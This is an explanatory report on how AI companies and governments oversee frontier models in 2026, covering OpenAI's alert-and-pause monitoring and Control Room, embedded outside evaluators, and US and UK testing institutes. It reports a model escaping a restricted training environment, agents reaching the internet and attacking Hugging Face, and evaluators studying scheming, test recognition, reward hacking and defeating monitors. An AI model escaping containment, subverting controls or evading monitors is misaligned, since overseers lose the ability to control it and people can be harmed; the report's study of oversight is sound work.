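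OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by August the company required much wider monitoring. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want the activity to continue, since uncertainty now leads to a pause.

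The rule soon stopped working as intended. On September 20 a model got out of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the delay, which appears to be the one Robinson complained about when he resigned. OpenAI aimed to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something, and staff then had 30 minutes to respond, so a serious alert should have led to a pause in about an hour.

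| 2026 | What the monitors covered | What happened after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding agents, after each session | People reviewed suspicious cases |
| By July | Whole sessions of the long-running model, as they happened | The monitor could pause the session; the user could resume it |
| August | Training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by Astra | Staff had 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the activity |
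| November | Research jobs connected to Control Room | A monitor could pause the job itself; output stopped within 35 seconds |

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the November system works. A monitor sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns. This default already applied to all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company was extending it to other research.

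The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the agent. If people take half an hour to decide, the agent can keep running for that half hour too. The bigger change is that a monitor can pause a job without waiting for a person, at least when it rates the risk high enough. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

Within eight months, OpenAI went from reading records afterwards to stopping agents almost immediately. Most of the progress followed incidents, which is further evidence that a frightened company can act quickly. But Control Room arrived about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI might not have had that long if the agents had worked much faster.

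### Who decides

Staff who can interrupt a job in an emergency may have no authority over whether the company uses a model at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's members as internal safety leaders, who can recommend anything from approving a deployment to demanding more tests. The board committee that Christiano joined reportedly has final approval, so the executives' decisions may not be final.

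The framework does apply to some internal use. Once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September, Astra became the first model to reach that level, for its hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used internally. But it objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework was not "much of a commitment". If executives can decide what counts as sufficient, the safety group's advice has an effect only to the extent that they are willing to take it.

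These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to revise them, and OpenAI said the new version would cover training and deployment together. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

Anthropic's scaling policy gives some authority to people outside its management by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain risk reports. But the Trust is deciding whether the company's overall risk is acceptable, which would not help a researcher who wanted to stop a particular agent the same day.

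The comparison with Google and Meta is less informative because METR's summary does not identify who can halt an internal agent, whether safety staff decide or advise, or who can overrule them. It does confirm that both companies gave METR information about how they monitor internal agents. METR could usefully ask about the five powers in its next assessment, which it tentatively planned for late 2026.

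Stix and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement than OpenAI's. A team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced model before anyone used it internally. The team would pay particular attention to scheming, because a scheming model could distort the results of every other test. It would also apply access limits and technical controls, then report to a separate oversight board.

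The board would decide whether the company could use the model internally, who could use it and for what. It could examine usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss and demand further outside tests. Stix and colleagues preferred a board of independent experts to one of employees, because the experts would have fewer conflicts of interest. If models became a matter of national security, government officials might sit on the board instead.

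| | OpenAI's framework | Stix and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the model | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders | A dedicated internal deployment team |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | An oversight board, preferably independent |
| When | Before deployment, or during development for models at the Critical level | Before any internal use of a highly advanced model |
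| Who could overrule the decision | A board committee oversees it | Whoever has the power to overrule or disband the board |

The last row is the proposal's weak point, as its supporters acknowledge. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues warn that an outside board could fail if other people can overrule or disband it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's board after it fired Sam Altman. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety staff OpenAI later dismissed, helped write the proposal.

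### Would people bypass a veto?

Executives could overrule a safety team's veto, and managers could get around it in less obvious ways. A research manager could call the use of a new model an "experiment" if the veto applied only to "deployment", or connect agents to a system that the safety team had never reviewed. Some uses may also escape monitoring without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's hacking tests did because the company had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest. Competitive pressure would give managers a reason to look for such gaps.

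Technical defaults make it harder to bypass the safety team quietly. If software blocks any job that lacks current permission, a manager who wants to ignore the team has to change the software or find someone who will grant permission. Either would probably leave a record. A chief executive could still order a bypass, but safety staff, board members or embedded evaluators would have something specific to object to. Legal duties to report internal use could also bring the bypass to a regulator's attention.

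A veto also has to be practical for the people exercising it. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and its monitor wrongly pauses 0.5% of them, producing 50 false alarms. If a safety reviewer needs half an hour to clear each one, that takes 25 hours a day, or about three full-time staff. At a million sessions a day, it would take more than 300. It is therefore understandable to let users clear ordinary alarms, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. A company could reserve the safety team's veto for severe alerts, new permissions and the first internal use of each model, which would require far fewer decisions.

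### Would a veto slow safety work too?

A halt to internal use can also stop safety researchers, who need the same models and chips as everyone else. OpenAI wrote that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many jobs, including some safety research, were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and tests continued while the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs stayed on hold. OpenAI needed some of that smaller work to decide whether the large runs were safe to start. A selective halt can therefore give safety work an advantage. If safety researchers got their agents back after three days and capabilities researchers after 14, the safety team would have 11 days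 to study the current model before others used it to build the next one. OpenAI did not publish how long its safety jobs waited, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual gain.

The advantage depends on someone deciding in advance which jobs count as safety work and where they can run. A company that has to sort thousands of jobs during an emergency will find it simpler to stop everything. Keeping a small, well-isolated set of machines for safety research would avoid that, and the safety team could use them in normal times too.

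Safety work should not be exempt from the veto, though, and someone outside the safety team needs to be able to stop its agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking tests that OpenAI ran to learn how dangerous its models were and what safeguards they needed. OpenAI had given them fewer protections than its public products have so that it could measure their full abilities. A safety team that runs thousands of agents could create similar risks, and it would have its own deadlines and reasons to dismiss an alarm as false.

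## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators could check a safety team's work as well as the company's models. Until recently, though, they usually saw only a finished model shortly before its release, and some had less than a week with it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few evaluators work on site.

### Why testing the finished model was not enough

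Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's staff were using it, for example by starting a rogue deployment or tampering with the training of its successor.

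Apollo also pointed out that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures. OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests in July, which nobody could have learned by questioning the model. An evaluator has to see which uses the monitors cover and what staff do after an alarm.

A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens outside testing, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. Evaluators on site can read records of the model's ordinary work, during which it has less reason to suspect a test.

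Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders do. But it argues that spotting a scheming model takes different skills from building one, and that an outside group can gather people with those skills and share them among several companies. Such a group can also read secret material and publish only its conclusions. Apollo was not neutral, since it wanted to do this work itself, but the July break-in is good evidence for its main point.

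### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

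OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own job:

- Apollo investigates whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, checks how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring).
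- Goodfire, an interpretability company, studies the inside of models to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

The table sets out the public terms. Those for Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; other numbers unknown. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
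| Length | Began in October 2026; end date unknown | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR and Goodfire: unknown |
| Scope | Anthropic's risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up its research | A separate, agreed subject for each organisation |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools, much as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the job |
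| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for set categories of information, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Publication delay | Unknown | OpenAI can request one |
| Dispute process | Unknown | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, or approach the committee directly |
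| Company's right to end the arrangement | Unknown | Unknown |

In September OpenAI asked assessors to give it time to fix what they found before publishing, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole, which an attacker could use the day after publication. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives people, because the fix might take months and the public might be using the model by then.

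The terms for ending these arrangements are unknown but could matter a great deal. If a company can end them at any time, evaluators have to consider whether an unwelcome report will prevent them from writing another. A fixed term with a notice period would reduce that pressure.

METR has shown that it can publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

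Readers will find it hard to judge who was right, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from METR's companion assessment. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

The review also came late for an early warning. METR published it on November 5, 16 weeks after the date of the models in question, though Anthropic's staff may have heard METR's doubts sooner.

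### Altman's promise and the White House Accord

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The following week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on what such arrangements should include.

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories ask companies to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. Evaluators should be able to speak privately to staff and directly to the board. No payment should depend on their findings, and companies should not retaliate for unflattering ones. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect specific interests such as security and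 intellectual property.

The White House Accord is less demanding. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, monitor their models, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results.

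Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord's text leaves open the possibility that its steps could later become law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form an internal monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

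OpenAI presented its pilot as a way of meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it plausibly does, and was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. But he noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise, and thought the company was probably retreating from it. A weak common standard can make a stronger promise easier to abandon, because a company can truthfully say it has done what was asked of everyone.

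### Why critics think OpenAI's pilot falls short

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can ask OpenAI for more and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refuses.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow scopes. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She valued interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

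Apollo can speak freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Such a list may help some employees, since one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said the reason was his contact with METR. But an employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to ask the company for permission to talk to an evaluator.

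Security is a better reason for limits, because evaluators with access to several companies' secrets are an attractive target. In August, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Even so, Anthropic evidently thought it could manage the security risk for six people.

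In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the work in their pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, thought OpenAI was acting as if Apollo's job were limited to one part of one model's training.

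OpenAI answered that the pilot provides models, training records, monitoring information, computing resources and staff help. Both descriptions could be true, because all those materials could come from one short stretch of training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced a much broader inquiry into whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Records from one part of training can help answer the first question but provide little evidence about internal use.

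A calculation shows how much the scope matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has tried to subvert its controls, and that any evidence is in only one of ten equally likely parts of its development. Evaluators who look in the right part would have a 90% chance of finding it.

If they can examine all ten parts and find nothing, the chance that the model tried falls from 30% to about 4%:

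(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04.

If they can examine only two parts, their chance of finding the evidence is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Finding nothing then lowers the 30% only to 26%:

(0.3 × 0.82) ÷ (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7) = 0.26.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Nightingale's researchers doubt that Apollo can reach a definitive result. A clean report from a narrow pilot should reassure people very little. But if Apollo found an attempt at subversion, that finding would be as serious as one from a broad inquiry.

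### How good is the comparison with bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside the largest American banks. Research on banks gives some reason for optimism. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. This was possible because supervisors pay most attention to the largest banks in each district, and a bank of a given size may rank among the largest in one district but not in another. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and did not grow more slowly. However, the study measured supervision in general, not the effect of placing examiners inside banks.

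The 2008 financial crisis showed how resident examiners can fail. In 2009 the New York Fed, which supervises many of the biggest banks, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Managers sought consensus, which slowed decisions and softened findings. One person told Beim's team they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks, meaning that examiners had begun to adopt the bank's point of view.

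Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. The New York Fed hired one such examiner, Carmen Segarra, in 2011 and fired her seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about conflicts of interest at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act quickly.

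All these examiners had legal powers that the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack:

| | US bank examiners | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The law requires regular on-site examinations | The company invites them |
| Information | For national banks, they can examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | They can use what the company opens to them and ask for more |
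| Obstruction | Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime | At most a breach of contract |
| Orders | Their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove executives | They can only advise, complain or publish |
| Publication | Their findings are mostly confidential | They can publish, subject to the company's redactions |

Beim's findings are worrying for AI evaluators. If examiners deferred to banks that had no right to refuse them information, METR and Apollo have even more reason to be careful with AI companies that can refuse.

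Evaluators do have one advantage, which is that they can publish. A bank examiner whose manager weakens a finding has few lawful ways to tell anyone, whereas Apollo could complain publicly about its access while the pilot was still running. But publicity can't force a company to change, and it works only if customers, legislators or the board respond.

AI companies could copy some protections from banking. Regulators rotate examiners between banks, and many senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Giving evaluators legal powers would take legislation. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

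### Independence from the host

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial criterion. It reported that by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI supplies it with computing power, equipment and desks.

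Access is harder to replace than money, because an evaluator can find another donor but only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's training records. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected how it prepared its spring report on internal agents, and some of the wording. Evaluators who know they will ask for access again next year can end up treating a company more gently even if it never threatens them.

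Working with several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. If OpenAI ended its agreement with METR, METR could still work at Anthropic, and news of the dismissal would embarrass OpenAI. METR's disagreement with Anthropic and Apollo's complaint about OpenAI are good evidence that both evaluators will criticise a host company, but they can't show how often evaluators decide to leave something out.

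Some of the other firms chosen are less independent. Accenture also does business with Anthropic, which would probably violate one of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role closely resembled contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but its work is more like an internal safety team's than an auditor's.

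Even independent evaluations may achieve little if their results carry little weight in decisions about developing models, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. Transluce's agreement helps here because the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. The committee can then act on evidence the public never sees, including results about internal-only models.

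### Too few qualified evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the supply of outside assessors for frontier models as "relatively nascent". METR's recent workload gives some idea of the shortage. Between late September and early November, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, testified to the US Senate, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's risk report and assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It also published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October.

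For that test, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Two skilled people can evidently do a lot in a short time, but few people have the necessary skills. If each of the Accord's six companies hosted three organisations with six people each, 108 evaluators would be needed. AI companies want to hire the same people, and can offer them shares worth far more than a nonprofit salary.

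Companies could meet the December deadline by hiring ordinary auditing firms instead. These firms could check whether a company followed its written procedures, but they might not notice when a model recognised that it was being tested. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess and methods consistent enough for their results to be compared. She added that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, so evaluators also need to test complete agents, which is expensive.

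Automated research will make the shortage worse. At the tenfold pace Davidson imagined, a company might replace its models long before a four-month assessment of them ended. Evaluators would need their own AI agents to read millions of records, compute to run those agents, and people who could check the agents' conclusions.

People learn this work largely by doing it, which is a reason to accept a pilot even on poor terms. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

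## Government AI testing institutes

Embedded evaluators work at a company's invitation. A government testing institute is in a stronger position because taxpayers fund it, its staff can hold security clearances, and it can consult colleagues who know classified details of weapons and cyberattacks. But it also depends on politicians, and a new government may change its purpose even if every AI company still cooperates.

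Britain and the United States both opened AI testing institutes in November 2023. Both countries have since changed their ruling party and renamed their institutes, so the institutes' history is good evidence on whether expertise, access and a public voice acquired early can survive a change in government priorities.

### The American institute under two presidents

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at his direction the next month, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before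 and after release.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute kept testing models, though many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

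The institute's access to companies' models even improved. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. NIST also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's aims. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it keeps refusing their requests. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

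The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements contained no provision for public transparency about testing.

The institute received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. It did 40 evaluations in two and a half years, or 16 a year, so it could have spent an average of at most about $625,000 on each. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee that the institute could use more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies, and he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty".

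A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would write the institute into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the institute will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the work would cost. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the higher figure.

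The institute's leadership has been less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration gave the post to Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Mitchell's article withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the institute altogether, so he may have lost only the directorship. Chris Fall replaced him, becoming at least the third director in little more than two years.

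### The executive order of June 2026

When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how well its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws, the US government already had a testing institute with experienced staff and agreements with companies. Trump gave most of the new work to other agencies, although someone who favours building such institutes early would expect the White House to enlarge the existing one.

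His order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

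The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only has to be available for consultation. That requirement was added late, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A May draft allowed the government 90 days with each model, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

There is a reasonable case for giving the NSA the lead, since it knows far more about hacking than a standards agency does, and a detailed public test of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. The other two choices, CISA and the Treasury, are harder to defend. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response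 to AI. The order also provided no new money.

The order leaves two gaps that matter for automated research. The tests cover only hacking, so they would miss a model that was poor at hacking but likely to sabotage safety research. The 30 days are also counted back from the first release to partners, so a company could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

Companies met White House officials on August 4 to discuss the framework, and the administration reportedly finalised it that month without publishing it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or what part the institute played in it.

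### The halt to publication

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The institute could keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The reporting relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

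The Republican senator Budd (2026) objected to the pause in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the institute.

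The institute has published at least one assessment since then. NIST's page for the institute under its latest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Either the pause was short or it did not cover every model.

This is only a partial recovery. In late 2024 the institute published reports on unreleased or newly released American models, which it tested jointly with its British counterpart. The reports that Budd praised and the one on GLM-5.2 are all about Chinese models. They are useful to a business choosing software, but nobody can learn from them whether an American company's next model is safe. In June the public learned what the institute thought of one American company's safeguards from the company itself, not from the institute.

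### Export controls on Anthropic's models

That company, Anthropic, released two versions of the same model on June 9: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

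The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports, issued the order. According to Cyber Security News, the bureau relied partly on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies. An analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

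A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the evidence so far was only verbal. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration code.

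There is no public sign that the testing institute asked for the controls or that the bureau consulted it first. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) noted that no report of an expert evaluation accompanied the decision. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The testing institute's known role came after the decision, when its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

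Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. If the account is accurate, the institute's opinion of the old safeguards would have been most useful on June 11. The institute could judge the evidence and the bureau, in the same department, could act on it, but nothing required the bureau to wait for the institute's judgment.

The episode also changed how other companies behaved. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now treat the voluntary framework as compulsory because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Cato, which usually disagrees with that left-leaning think tank, also called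 the framework a "licensing system in disguise". The government can evidently hold back a model in practice, but the institute with the most experience of testing models does not have that power.

### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI.

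The British institute has much more money than the American one. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2025)), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations. With 2% annual inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real cut of 16%. DSIT also reserved the right to move money away from programmes that disappoint, so the funding is not guaranteed. But an institute that knows roughly what it will have for four years can hire people and start long projects more easily than one whose budget Congress sets annually.

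By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. It also funds outside research. A £5 million fund for work on AI security offered grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In July 2025 the institute launched the larger Alignment Project with partners that included the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The project began with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. Some of this money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. This is less worrying for university grants than it would be for the testing itself, but a government could avoid the concern by providing all the money.

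Companies continue to give the AI Security Institute early access to their models. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and its sabotage tests included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. The institute has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

The UK's AI Security Institute is more outspoken than its American counterpart. It names the models it tests and has published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. In 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

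On November 30, 2026, the AI Security Institute and Downing Street both published a letter from the institute's directors to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Officials who can write openly to the head of government have an unusually direct way to be heard. However, the joint publication suggests that ministers were content for the public to read this letter, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen to an unwelcome one.

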